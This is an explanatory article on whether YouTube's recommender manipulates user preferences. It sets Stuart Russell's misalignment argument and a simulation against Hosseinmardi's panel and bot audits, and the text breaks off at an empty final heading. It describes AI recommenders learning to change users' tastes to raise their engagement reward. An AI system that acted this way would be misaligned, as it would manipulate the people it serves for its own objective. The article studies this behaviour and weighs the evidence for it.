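# Homa Hosseinmardi's YouTube audits and the claim that recommenders manipulate user preferences

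## The claim that recommenders change what people want

A recommender is software that chooses which items, such as videos or posts, a platform shows each user. Recommenders produce YouTube's home page, the suggestions beside a YouTube video, and the feeds of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. Because a platform holds far more items than anyone could look through, the recommender estimates which ones each user is most likely to respond to and puts those at the top. AFP's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) describes recommenders as sets of rules "that predict what you will engage with".

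Engagement means measurable use of a platform, such as clicks and watch time. A recommender maximizes engagement when its designers train it to pick the items that produce the most of it. Companies like engagement as a target because they can record it for every user and it earns advertising revenue. Engagement differs from preference, which is what a person wants to watch or values. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) points out that a viewer may finish a video out of enjoyment, out of fear or to check whether it is true. Watch time alone cannot reliably separate these reasons.

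Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and lead author of a widely used AI textbook, argues that recommenders built to maximize engagement change what their users want because doing so gets them to click more. He and other AI-safety researchers treat this as an early case of misalignment, in which a system's objective differs from what people want from it.

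Homa Hosseinmardi, an assistant professor at UCLA, works in computational social science, which uses large digital records to study social behavior. Her YouTube studies ask how much of what people watch is due to the recommender and how much to the people themselves. In the best known, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues used automated accounts that copied real viewing histories, and concluded that popular accounts of the "widespread and profound manipulative impact of algorithms" are overstated. In milder remarks to her university's press office at the time, she said that the accusations against YouTube "hold some merit", but that users have significant agency and might have watched the same content, or worse, without any recommendations (Reissman and Gardiner, *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't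 Radicalizing People*). She titled a November 2025 seminar *Overexamined Algorithms and Overlooked Agency* (ISI, 2025), but its abstract still attributes political viewing to a complicated mix of user preferences, platform features (including recommenders), and supply and demand across the wider web. She therefore thinks critics have overrated the recommender's effect, but does not claim that it has none.

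Hosseinmardi and her co-authors do not mention Russell or AI safety in the 2024 paper, so any comparison of the two positions has to draw on separate texts. The two sides also do not always mean the same thing by "manipulation".

### Russell's argument

Russell set out the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping AI systems under human control. He says companies typically design the algorithms that select content on social media to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. He writes that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than the more obvious one of showing people things they already like. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (Freitas-Groff, 2021) quotes the passage at length.

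A recommender has to guess what a user will click on, and it guesses right more often when the user reliably clicks on one kind of item than when their tastes are varied and shifting. Russell adds an empirical premise, that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. If that is right, an objective that contains nothing about politics still rewards moving people toward the extremes. Russell asserts that this does happen. He writes that the algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", meaning the user's mind, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He then asks the reader to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

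Whether training rewards a recommender for changing users' tastes depends on how many future steps the reward covers. Suppose, as an invented example, that one video has a 50% chance of a click now and leaves the user's tastes unchanged, so that each of the next ten recommendations also has a 50% chance. Another video has only a 40% chance now, but it changes the user's tastes so that each of the next ten has a 60% chance. A myopic system, which maximizes reward at the next step only, picks the first video. Under long-horizon optimization, which means training a system to maximize total reward over many future steps, the second video is better because it leads to 6.4 expected clicks rather than 5.5. A myopic system may still change people's tastes, but as a side effect that its training does not reward.

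Computing's *Social media* reports that Russell repeated the claim in his BBC Reith Lectures, saying that these algorithms were already more successful than any dictator in history at changing what people take in. In a 2022 interview, the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?*, he said that each interaction is a small nudge and that hundreds of nudges a day can add up to a large change in a person. But when asked whether algorithms are destroying society, he replied that "we actually don't know the answer", because social media companies hold the records of what people click, swipe and dismiss, and researchers cannot get access to them. When he went on to say that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people, he added "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". With that qualification, the claim is a prediction from theory about systems whose behavior he had not been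 able to observe, which is much weaker than the sentence about fascism.

By then YouTube had become the standard illustration of misaligned AI. A January 2020 Quanta Magazine article on Russell's research program described the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a robot that turns the world into a paper clip factory, then called YouTube's pursuit of viewing time "the most alarming example" of the problem in real life. The article relied on one researcher's experience. After she watched footage of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube offered her white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial; videos about vegetarianism led to ones about veganism, and videos about jogging led to ones about ultramarathons. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then an AI researcher at Berkeley, said in the article that he would probably not have chosen this as the first large-scale test of the technology. YouTube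 was a useful example because it was familiar, it affected billions of people, and it could do harm without anyone at the company intending it.

The example is still in use, though not always with Russell's mechanism attached. In *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People* (2026), Rosenstein, an engineer who helped to create Facebook's "like" button, blames "economic misalignment", meaning that addiction is more profitable than connection. On that account the fault lies in how companies make money, and the software need not have learned to change people's minds. Russell argued the general case in October 2026, after OpenAI scrapped a planned model that had shown signs of misalignment in tests. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of his interview with the news site The Information, he called perfect alignment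 unattainable and compared trying to set a machine's objective in advance to King Midas's wish.

### Amplification, preference shift and manipulation

Discussions of YouTube run together three claims that need different evidence. The jogging example can serve for all of them.

A recommender amplifies content when it leads people to see more of that content than they would have seen without the recommender. Suppose a jogger would have found two ultramarathon videos by searching, but watches twenty because the sidebar keeps offering them. The recommender has amplified those videos even if the jogger's tastes haven't changed. To establish amplification, a researcher needs a good estimate of what the same person would have watched with no recommender.

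A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, caused by what the recommender shows them. For example, a jogger might come to want ultramarathon videos and look for them even on a site that recommends nothing. Viewing records are poor evidence of such a shift because they show what people watched, not what they wanted. Researchers could get better evidence by varying what people see and then measuring their tastes or opinions outside the feed.

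In the sense relevant to Russell's argument, a system manipulates users when it changes their preferences because the change raises its reward. For the jogger, this would mean that the system recommends ultramarathon videos because, in training, users who acquired that taste went on to click more. Evidence about the jogger cannot show whether this happened, because the answer depends on how the company trained the system and whether training would have favored the same videos if they had left the jogger's tastes unchanged.

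A recommender, like a newspaper, can amplify content without shifting anyone's preferences, and can shift preferences without manipulating anyone. The *Quanta* article moved from amplification to changed preferences in a single parenthesis, which described the YouTube algorithm as "amplifying those impulses, thereby making them easier to satisfy". Its evidence, a list of what YouTube had offered one viewer, bears at most on amplification. Hosseinmardi's phrase "manipulative impact" is also looser than Russell's usage. Her paper addresses the accusation that platforms amplify extreme content and so drive users toward conspiratorial beliefs. It measures the political leaning of the videos that automated accounts watch and are recommended.

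None of these definitions specifies when a change in someone's preferences is bad, and Russell admits that he can't either. In the World Economic Forum interview, he observed that reading the *Financial Times* changes a person's preferences, that most people approve of what a university education does to students and disapprove of what a cult does to its members, and that nobody has a good general account of the difference. Asking the people who have changed helps little, since they endorse their new views and think they were deluded before. According to *Quanta*, Russell has proposed that machines should learn people's "meta-preferences", their views on which ways of changing preferences are acceptable. Defining manipulation by the system's reward avoids some of this difficulty because the definition depends on why the change happened, but outsiders can rarely prove that.

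### The objection that extreme content gets clicks anyway

In April 2021 Zach Freitas-Groff asked on a personal blog whether there was any evidence, especially empirical evidence, that this is happening. Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that current systems do. On this view, making people more predictable is hard, and whatever a recommender gained by it would be negligible next to random noise and the gain from showing people what they are already inclined to click on.

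A participant in the online discussion of the post proposed testing this by asking whether training would still produce a recommender that shows people a lot of extreme political content if such content did not make anyone's views more predictable. The participant guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. If so, the effect on users' minds does not help explain the recommender's behavior, since a system trained only to get immediate clicks would recommend the same videos. The recommender might still amplify extreme content, and users' preferences might even shift as a result, but this would not be manipulation.

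Others in the discussion defended Russell. One argued that it makes no difference whether an algorithm "intends" to radicalize people, because training favors whatever strategy scores best, including changing users if that scores well. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the argument requires an algorithm with intentions, but the test still applies, since it concerns which strategy scores well and why. Another participant pointed out that Facebook had at least experimented with deep reinforcement learning, a method that can plan over several steps, to manage its notifications. This shows that a company had tried a relevant kind of method, but it is little evidence of what the system learned.

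Freitas-Groff also distinguished preferences from information. When a recommender introduces someone to an unfamiliar channel, it makes their later clicks easier to predict, which it has an incentive to do, but the person may have wanted that sort of thing all along and not known where to find it. One reply was that it is hard to say whether someone who changes sides on abortion after months of videos has acquired information or a new preference. This makes preference shifts hard to measure, because most behavior that would indicate a new taste could also mean the person had found something they already wanted.

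### A simulation of the incentive

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, presents one of the mathematical models behind the claim. It appeared the same year as Russell's interview. The researchers trained recommenders on a simulated platform with simulated users, so they could read each user's true preferences at every step, which is impossible on a real platform.

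They represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a vector *u*, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow pointing in some direction. Each item is a vector *x* of the same kind. The engagement the user gets from an item is the product of the two:

*r* = *u* · *x*

For arrows of length one, the product is 1 when the item and preferences point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. At each step the recommender offers a slate of items and the user picks one, with a probability proportional to how common the item is in the slate multiplied by e^(β*u*·*x*). β sets how consistently the user picks what suits them. If two items are equally common and have products of 1 and 0, a user with β = 1 picks the better match about 73% of the time, and a user with β = 4 picks it about 98% of the time. The same slate therefore produces more engagement from more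 predictable users, as Russell argues.

Carroll and colleagues made β depend on a user's preferences, so that users with certain tastes are more predictable than others. They also let preferences change, following a model from economics. Simulated users drift toward "convenient" preferences, the ones that the content they expect to see will satisfy, but partly keep their current ones. A recommender can therefore bring its users to like something by showing them a lot of it.

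To judge whether a shift in preferences is unwanted, the researchers needed a baseline. The ideal baseline would be how preferences develop in someone who can see all available content and choose freely among it. Since no such person exists, they used the preferences that users develop under a recommender that picks items at random, and called these changes "natural" shifts. A recommender's score is the sum of three quantities: the engagement its items produce given the user's current preferences, the value of those items judged by the user's initial preferences, and their value judged by the "natural" preferences. A system that completely replaced someone's tastes and then satisfied the new ones perfectly would score high on the first quantity and low on the other two.

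The team trained myopic and long-horizon recommenders, each in an unpenalized version optimized for engagement alone and a penalized version optimized for all three quantities.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
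| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The plain long-horizon recommender produced 31% more engagement than the plain myopic one by moving users' preferences away from where they started and concentrating them in one region. By the end, it was serving items that had no value under users' original preferences. Its total score was 35% worse than the myopic recommender's, which was 40% worse than the penalized long-horizon recommender's. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction but less strongly, so myopic training reduced the problem without removing it.

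The penalized recommender's lead is less impressive because it was trained to maximize the same sum the researchers used to score it. The comparison between the two plain recommenders is more informative. Neither was given any instruction about preferences, but the one that optimized over a longer horizon learned to change users' preferences because doing so increased its reward.

Carroll and colleagues say, however, that they chose the simulation's set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may not all have that property. The simulation assumed that some tastes make people markedly more predictable and that a feed can move people toward those tastes within a short run of choices. These are the two assumptions Russell's critics would challenge most strongly. The paper states that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences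 in practice "has yet to be measured". Some readers overlooked this. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, announced that the study had revealed that "certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences", without saying in that sentence that the users were simulated.

The paper proposed a practical way to begin measuring how recommenders change preferences. The team trained a model on 10,000 short simulated histories of slates and choices to infer preferences and forecast how they would change under a recommender that nobody had yet deployed. The long-horizon recommenders ranked in the same order whether the team used the forecast preferences or the true ones. A platform could try this with its own records before a launch, but it would have to assume a rule linking what people choose to what they want, and that link is in dispute.

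### How far ahead deployed recommenders look

Russell's mechanism could not operate if every recommender in use were myopic. Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders as traditionally myopic but report a growing trend toward optimizing long-term engagement, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions raise its total reward. They cite work led by YouTube and Meta, among others, and report that it significantly improved real-world performance. Outsiders cannot tell from such papers how much of YouTube's recommender was trained this way in the years Hosseinmardi studied.

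Among more recent engineering papers, *RecoMind* (2025) reports significant gains in engagement from a live test of a reinforcement-learning recommender on a video streaming platform, but also calls the move from conventional training costly and risky. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that companies hesitate to train directly on whether users keep coming back because that signal is sparse, arrives late, and is hard to trace to any one recommendation. Its method rewards earlier behavior as a stand-in. Netflix engineers take a similar approach in *GenRec* (2026), weighting each short-term event by how strongly events of that type have correlated with long-term satisfaction in past data. They describe this as easier to deploy and maintain than full reinforcement learning.

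These halfway methods pose a problem for both sides of the argument. They are not strictly myopic, since they favor items that tend to precede long-term use, and some of those items may do so because they change people. But they do not plan a sequence of recommendations to change a user's views, as Russell's "chain of content" would require. The time horizon also matters when a system uses reinforcement learning. *RecoMind* optimizes within a session, a single unbroken stretch of use, so it can gain from putting someone in the mood for another episode but not from a change in their politics that would take months to increase their use.

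## What four years of browsing records show about YouTube

If YouTube's recommender were leading large numbers of people to extreme videos, some sign of it should appear in what they watched. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) looked for such signs in a panel study, which records the real behavior of a fixed group of people over time. The audience-measurement company Nielsen keeps a nationally representative panel of Americans and logs the web addresses they visit on desktop computers. The researchers studied the 309,813 panelists who visited YouTube at least once between January 2016 and December 2019. Together, they watched videos 21.4 million times over those four years.

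To identify political videos, the researchers used lists of channels from two earlier studies. They sorted 974 channels into six categories and gave each video the category of its channel: far left, left, center, anti-woke, right or far right. The far-right category included channels of the "alt-right", a loose white supremacist movement. The anti-woke channels had little in common except opposition to progressive social justice movements and to institutions such as universities and the mainstream press. Some of their hosts interviewed far-right guests, and critics suspected these channels of leading viewers to the far right.

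About a fifth of the videos were no longer available when the researchers looked them up. They estimated each missing video's category from what the viewer had watched and browsed around the same time. They counted a missing video as political only when the estimate was fairly certain, so their totals for far-right viewing are probably too low.

### A small audience that watched more

News of all kinds made up 11% of viewing time, and the 974 political channels made up about 3%. Each month the researchers grouped people by the kind of political channel they mainly watched. The far-right group contained about 0.05% of users and shrank slightly after peaking at the end of 2016. But the researchers estimate that 335,000 Americans watched at least some far-right content in an average month.

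Far-right videos' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, a faster rise than for news as a whole. Since the audience did not grow, its members must have been watching more. Perhaps far-right channels were producing more videos, or less committed viewers had stopped watching. The recommender may also have kept offering more far-right videos to people who already liked them. That would be amplification, but counting far-right viewers would not detect it, because it would increase viewing time without increasing the number of viewers. Hosseinmardi and her co-authors accept that recommendations could be driving the heaviest consumers' viewing.

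To find out whether the recommender was responsible for far-right viewing, Hosseinmardi's team compared people's YouTube habits with their browsing elsewhere, looked up the page each person had visited just before each video, and checked whether far-right videos became more common as people kept watching.

### Browsing outside YouTube

If the recommender were creating an appetite for far-right videos that people did not otherwise have, they should consume more of this material on YouTube than elsewhere. If they brought the appetite with them, their browsing should match their viewing. The team sorted 3,362 news sites by the political leaning of their audiences and calculated a ratio for each group of YouTube viewers:

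risk ratio = (probability that a member of the group visits far-right sites) ÷ (probability that a random YouTube user does)

The ratio was about 3 for the right and far-right groups and 2.2 for the anti-woke group. The anti-woke figure suggests that these viewers leaned toward the far right, regardless of how the channels' owners saw their own politics.

This is good evidence that far-right viewers had interests that extended well beyond YouTube, and it is hard to believe that most of them were indifferent people who watched whatever came up next. But the ratio doesn't show which interest came first. Someone may have read Breitbart for years before looking for similar videos, or may have picked up the taste on YouTube in 2015 and gone on to Breitbart afterward. A Facebook feed could have started both habits. If YouTube had changed people's tastes, they would look for the new kind of content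 elsewhere too, so we should expect a high ratio whether YouTube changed their tastes or merely served them.

The recommender may also respond to what people browse elsewhere. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, sent automated browsers to news articles and then collected the recommendations on YouTube's homepage. The recommended videos became more similar to known false claims in Chrome, which by default lets Google track visits to many other sites, but not in Brave, which blocks such tracking. The result is preliminary and the change was very small, 0.0134 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. If the result holds up, people's browsing and their YouTube viewing agree partly because YouTube uses the browsing to choose recommendations.

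### The page before each video

Only people already watching a video see the suggestions beside it. If those suggestions were the main route to far-right videos, most views of those videos should come directly after another YouTube video. The researchers found that 36% did, while 41% came from a link outside YouTube. The table gives the figures for all six categories, with a column that combines views from the homepage and views from a previous video.

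| Category of video | Another YouTube video | YouTube homepage | These two together | Outside link | Search | Channel page or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 28% | 9% | 37% | 48% | 10% | 6% |
| Left | 40% | 11% | 51% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| Center | 32% | 9% | 41% | 40% | 14% | 5% |
| Anti-woke | 39% | 12% | 51% | 36% | 7% | 6% |
| Right | 38% | 7% | 45% | 40% | 9% | 6% |
| Far right | 36% | 8% | 44% | 41% | 6% | 9% |

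The paper concludes that people were roughly twice as likely to reach a far-right video from elsewhere, including the homepage, as from a previous video. This understates the recommender's possible role, because the homepage also carries recommendations. If the homepage is counted, the recommender could have supplied up to 44% of far-right views, slightly more than outside links did. The true share may be lower, because YouTube says the homepage also shows subscriptions and the latest news, and because viewers can get from one video to another by clicking a link in the first one's description.

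The recommender's share may also be higher. Nielsen credited only the browser tab in front, so a view that seemed to follow an outside page may have followed a recommendation in another tab. The paper presents this test as setting an upper limit on the recommender's share, but its limitations section describes the figure for previous videos as a lower limit, which is the better description.

The comparison between categories is more reliable than any single percentage, because the homepage and the tabs complicate the figures for every kind of video. Far-right videos depended less on the two recommendation routes than left or anti-woke videos did. The records therefore show no sign that the recommender favored far-right videos over others, though it may have increased viewing in every category.

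A larger difficulty is that the previous page is only the last step on the way to a video. Suppose YouTube recommends a far-right channel to someone in March, she likes it, and she opens its videos from links on a forum for the rest of the year. The records will contain one view that followed a recommendation and dozens that followed an outside link. She would also need recommendations less the more they had changed her tastes. The referral figures are therefore fair evidence of how people reached particular videos, but they are a poor guide to how people came to want them.

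### Position within a session

The longer people keep watching, the more chances the recommender has to influence what they choose. The researchers divided viewing into sessions, allowing a gap of up to an hour after a video and up to ten minutes after any other YouTube page. In sessions of at least 20 videos, they gave each video a position between 0 and 1:

position = (*i* − 1) ÷ (*M* − 1)

A video's position in a session runs from 0 for the first video to 1 for the last, so the fifth of 21 videos has position 0.2. Far-right videos were spread almost evenly across positions, with slightly more near the beginning. If recommendations were drawing people toward the far right as they watched, these videos should be concentrated near 1. They also made up a smaller share of longer sessions, which contained more viewing unrelated to news.

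These results are strong evidence against the popular picture of the "rabbit hole", in which someone starts with a mild video and a chain of suggestions leads them to an extreme one in one sitting. They are weaker evidence against slower effects. If someone watched one far-right video per session in January and three per session in June, spread evenly through each session, the test would not detect the change. Russell's argument, which involves hundreds of small nudges a day, is about this slower kind of change. Also, 80% of sessions consisted of a single video, so on most visits the recommender's main opportunity to influence viewing was the homepage, and a test based on the order of videos can't measure the homepage's effect.

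The researchers followed people's group membership from month to month, which gives some evidence on slower change. Most people who stayed politically active on YouTube stayed in the same group. About 4% of the right-wing group moved to the far-right group the next month, compared with 2% of the anti-woke group, 1% of the center and almost nobody on the left. People who left the anti-woke group were more likely to move to the left, center or right than to the far right, so the researchers rejected the idea that anti-woke channels were a gateway to the far right.

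Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, had drawn a more worrying conclusion from 72 million comments. They found that people who at first commented only on milder channels consistently went on to comment on alt-right ones, and made up a significant fraction of all alt-right commenters. The two findings are compatible. If 2,000 of a mild channel's 100,000 viewers move to a far-right channel with 4,000 viewers, only 2% of the mild audience has moved, but half of the far-right audience came from the mild channel. Commenters are also likely to be keener than people who only watch. Both studies describe movement between kinds of channel, but neither could establish whether recommendations caused it.

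### Recording the recommendations too

Nielsen's records contain what people watched but not what YouTube suggested to them. Someone who ignored a hundred far-right suggestions would look the same in them as someone who never received any. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues collected some of this missing data for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2023). They paid 1,181 Americans to install a browser extension that saved the suggestions beside each video they watched between July and December 2020, after YouTube had changed its recommender to demote borderline content. The researchers used experts' lists of "alternative" and "extremist" channels, which roughly match the anti-woke and far-right categories.

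Only 6% of participants watched any extremist video, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel produced 85% of the views. To count rabbit holes, the researchers applied four conditions in turn:

- 7.3% of participants followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video.
- 5.4% did so from a video in a less extreme category.
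- 4.7% did so when they did not subscribe to the recommended channel.
- 3.0% did so when they subscribed to no channel of that kind.

The cases that met all four conditions made up 0.01% of video visits. This is more direct evidence than anything in the Nielsen data, and it also suggests that people seldom discovered extreme channels through the suggestions beside videos in late 2020. Like the Nielsen data, however, it leaves out homepage suggestions, because the extension saved only those on video pages. The last two conditions also exclude anyone who had subscribed because of an earlier recommendation.

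The participants who watched these channels tended to be those who had expressed high levels of sexism and racial resentment in a 2018 survey, which suggests that their attitudes came first. Chen and colleagues warn that YouTube might have introduced some of them to such content, and increased their resentment, before 2018. They say they cannot make causal claims.

The researchers did find that the recommender kept suggesting extremist videos to people who were already interested in them. When someone was watching an extremist video, 41% of the suggestions led to another one. Nyhan said in the University of Exeter's *Subscriptions drive views of extremist videos on YouTube, study shows* that YouTube's algorithms were "hosting it for free and funneling it to subscribers".

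Neither study covered phones. About twice as many people visited YouTube each month on mobile devices as on desktop computers, according to the 2021 paper's estimate.

### Preferences and attitudes

Hosseinmardi and colleagues concede that their evidence cannot rule out the recommender as a cause of traffic to far-right videos. They call the evidence "more consistent with users simply having a preference for the content they consume". YouTube was less careful in its own account, published the following month. The company wrote that recent papers had concluded that recommendations "aren't actually steering viewers towards extreme content", and then described political viewing in words very close to the 2021 paper's abstract.

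The researchers' conclusion is reasonable as an account of where far-right viewers were getting their videos, but it is weaker as a claim about preferences, because the team had to infer those from viewing and browsing.

*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) measured attitudes separately from viewing. The study surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained their YouTube histories for the time between. The surveys asked how willing people were to support groups that broke the law or used violence for their side on issues such as abortion and immigration. Among those with enough recorded viewing, 52 had become markedly more extreme and 286 had changed little.

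The language in the videos the 52 watched contained 6.8% more anger and 13% more grievance. Angry videos may have changed these people, or people whose views were already hardening may have chosen angrier videos. The first explanation fits the timing poorly, since the anger in their viewing fell by about 30% between the first and last quarters of the year, while it rose in the other group. Chandio and Nithyanand had no record of what YouTube recommended to anyone, so they could not tell whether the recommender had played any part.

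## What bot experiments show about recommendations

An audit tests a deployed system from outside by feeding it controlled behavior and recording what it returns. To audit YouTube, researchers usually have bots watch chosen videos, then save the recommendations that follow.

### The comparison that earlier audits lacked

*Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), the largest of the earlier audits, used 100,000 automated viewers. Each was trained on 100 videos from one of five political positions, from very left to very right. The first recommendation on the homepage was then very right for 65.5% of very-right viewers and very left for 58% of very-left ones. As the viewers went on to follow "up next" suggestions, the share of recommendations from channels that other researchers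 had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. The political slant of the videos hardly changed. For very-right viewers, it went from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1.

These figures are good evidence that YouTube offers partisans like-minded videos. Whether it makes their viewing more partisan depends on what a person with the same history would have watched otherwise. A homepage that puts a very-right video first 65% of the time would have a moderating effect on someone who would otherwise pick such videos 80% of the time, but the opposite effect on someone who would pick them 40% of the time. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on what real users click. Their bots had also watched only videos of one political leaning, which Hosseinmardi's team considered far more partisan content than any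 real person watches.

In *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) found mild ideological echo chambers, which they attribute mainly to users' own behavior. The recommender favored videos similar to the one on screen, but Brown and colleagues found no sign that it led people to increasingly extreme ones. In an earlier version of this audit, which Hosseinmardi's team discusses, human participants followed fixed viewing rules, so it also did not record what they would have chosen for themselves.

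### Four bots for each viewer

Hosseinmardi and colleagues designed their 2024 experiment to supply this comparison. They again used Nielsen's desktop panel, with 87,988 Americans recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. They extracted 24,871 histories, each a run of 120 consecutive videos, from people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. Only 1.12% of the histories fell into the far-right group, so a random sample would have contained almost none. The team therefore selected 125 histories: 93 from the far-right group, including all 17 with the heaviest far-right viewing, and 32 from centrist viewers.

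Four bots, each logged in to its own Google account, worked through every history. For the first 60 videos all four watched exactly what the real person had watched, so YouTube had the same information about each of them. For the next 60 they went separate ways:

- The control bot continued with the real person's history.
- One counterfactual bot always took the top video in the sidebar.
- Another took a random video from the first 30 in the sidebar.
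- Another took a random video from the first 15 on the homepage.

The bots simulated a counterfactual in which the person stopped choosing videos and accepted whatever YouTube offered. They watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes, because watch time affects later recommendations. YouTube gives slightly different recommendations even to identical accounts, so the researchers repeated the experiment two or three times for most viewing histories, for a total of 1,304 runs.

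They measured the result with a partisan score for each channel's political leaning, with zero at the center and positive values to the right. Each video received its channel's score. The standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, was 0.08, and the team counted anything more than two standard deviations to the right as far right. This cut-off is statistical, whereas the 2021 study used lists of known channels, so a "far-right" video here need not come from a white supremacist. The scores agreed only moderately with such lists, with a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean identical order.

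The paper then defines a viewer's preference as a difference:

preference = (control bot's partisan score) − (counterfactual bot's partisan score)

If the control bot's videos average 0.20 and the top-of-sidebar bot's videos average 0.12, the preference is 0.08. A positive number means the viewer went on to watch more right-leaning videos than YouTube's recommendations alone would have supplied. The preference compares two sets of videos and does not measure whether anyone's tastes changed.

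### Recommendations milder than viewers' own choices

The gap was positive for all three rules.

| Rule the counterfactual bot followed | Baseline gap | Gap in standard deviations | Extra gap for each far-right video among the first 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of sidebar | 0.029 | 0.36 | 0.003 |
| Random from sidebar | 0.016 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Random from homepage | 0.047 | 0.59 | 0.002 |

The baseline gaps are regression estimates rather than plain averages. A regression is an equation that estimates how the gap varies with several things at once, and the baseline is what remains after accounting for the number of center, right and far-right videos in the first half of the history and how far the bot had got into the second half. The last column has more practical importance, because it shows that twenty extra far-right videos in the first half widen the top-of-sidebar gap by about 0.06,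 twice the baseline gap. For centrist viewers the bots hardly differed; the effect size in the preprint by Hosseinmardi and colleagues is below 0.2, which researchers conventionally regard as small. The recommender therefore had its moderating effect mainly on the people critics worry about most, although the figures for the heaviest viewers come from just 17 histories.

If each recommendation led to a slightly more extreme one, the gap between the counterfactual bots and the control bot would have narrowed over the 60 steps. The researchers found no significant trend in the gap. Results were similar for far-left viewers, and for the 17 heaviest far-right histories when the bots subscribed to the three channels each person watched most.

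This is better evidence than browsing records or the earlier audits could provide, and it counts heavily against the idea that a passive viewer who lets YouTube choose will end up watching extreme videos. Two features of the design limit what else we can conclude from it.

A low partisan score can come from moderate politics or from no politics at all. A bot that alternates between far-right commentary and cooking has a much lower average score than one that watches only the commentary. Some of the moderating effect may therefore come from recommendations of non-political videos rather than more moderate political ones. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites a large study of YouTube Shorts in which recommendations quickly moved from political subjects to entertainment.

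The control bot repeats choices that real people made with recommendations in front of them, so it also doesn't show what they would watch if YouTube recommended nothing. Suppose three of the 30 videos in a man's sidebar are far right, and he clicks on one of those three every time. A bot that picks at random will land on one only a tenth of the time. The formula counts the whole difference as his preference. He did choose the videos, but without the sidebar he might never have come across them. So recommendations can be less extreme than what users choose and still increase how much extreme content they watch.

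### Bursts of partisan viewing

An average could hide a recommender that responds too strongly when someone suddenly watches several extreme videos close together, a possibility the 2021 panel study had raised. Hosseinmardi and colleagues defined a burst as at least two, three or four videos of one political category in a single session. They compared people before and after their first burst with similar people who never watched more than one such video per session. After a burst of four far-right videos, daily far-right viewing rose by about 31 seconds (±19.5 seconds) more than in the comparison group. The increases were largest for anti-woke videos. The researchers warned against reading this as cause and effect, since people may watch several videos in a row because they are already more interested.

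The bots made it possible to check whether the recommender was responsible. Some real viewers had watched a burst within the last six videos of the first half, so all four of their bots had watched it too. If YouTube had responded by recommending many similar videos, the counterfactual bots should have watched more partisan material, and the gap between them and the real viewers should have narrowed. Instead, the gap widened under all three rules as far-right bursts grew from two videos to four. The real viewers kept watching partisan videos more than the recommendations would have led them to.

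Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that bursts predict later viewing because they signal "a change in user preferences toward more extreme content". The evidence supports their conclusion that a sudden surge in extreme recommendations was not the reason, but it does not establish that preferences changed. A burst could equally be the first visible sign of an interest the person had had for years. If preferences did change, the experiment cannot show why, because it begins after the burst. The cause may have been an election, a friend, a forum or a recommendation that YouTube made the week before.

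### How quickly YouTube drops an old interest

Critics have also claimed that recommenders keep offering people extreme videos long after they have lost interest. To test this, the researchers had bots follow the viewing histories of 44 far-right users and then switch to a centrist's. Half the bots switched after 30 videos and half after 120.

Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar's suggestions were indistinguishable from those a centrist would get. The change was equally fast whether the bot had watched 30 far-right videos or 120. This makes sense if the sidebar depends mostly on the video now playing. The homepage adjusted more slowly. Its average score approached the center after about 30 videos, but a small share of far-right videos remained after 90, and the longer history had a stronger lasting effect.

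A bot can get through 30 videos quickly, but a person may take much longer. Someone who watched 140 videos over the 15 months of the panel, the minimum for inclusion in the study, would need more than three months to watch 30. The test also assumes that the person has already switched completely. It shows that the recommender doesn't trap people who do so, but someone who still clicks on the occasional far-right suggestion might take much longer to leave.

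### Limits of the bot experiment

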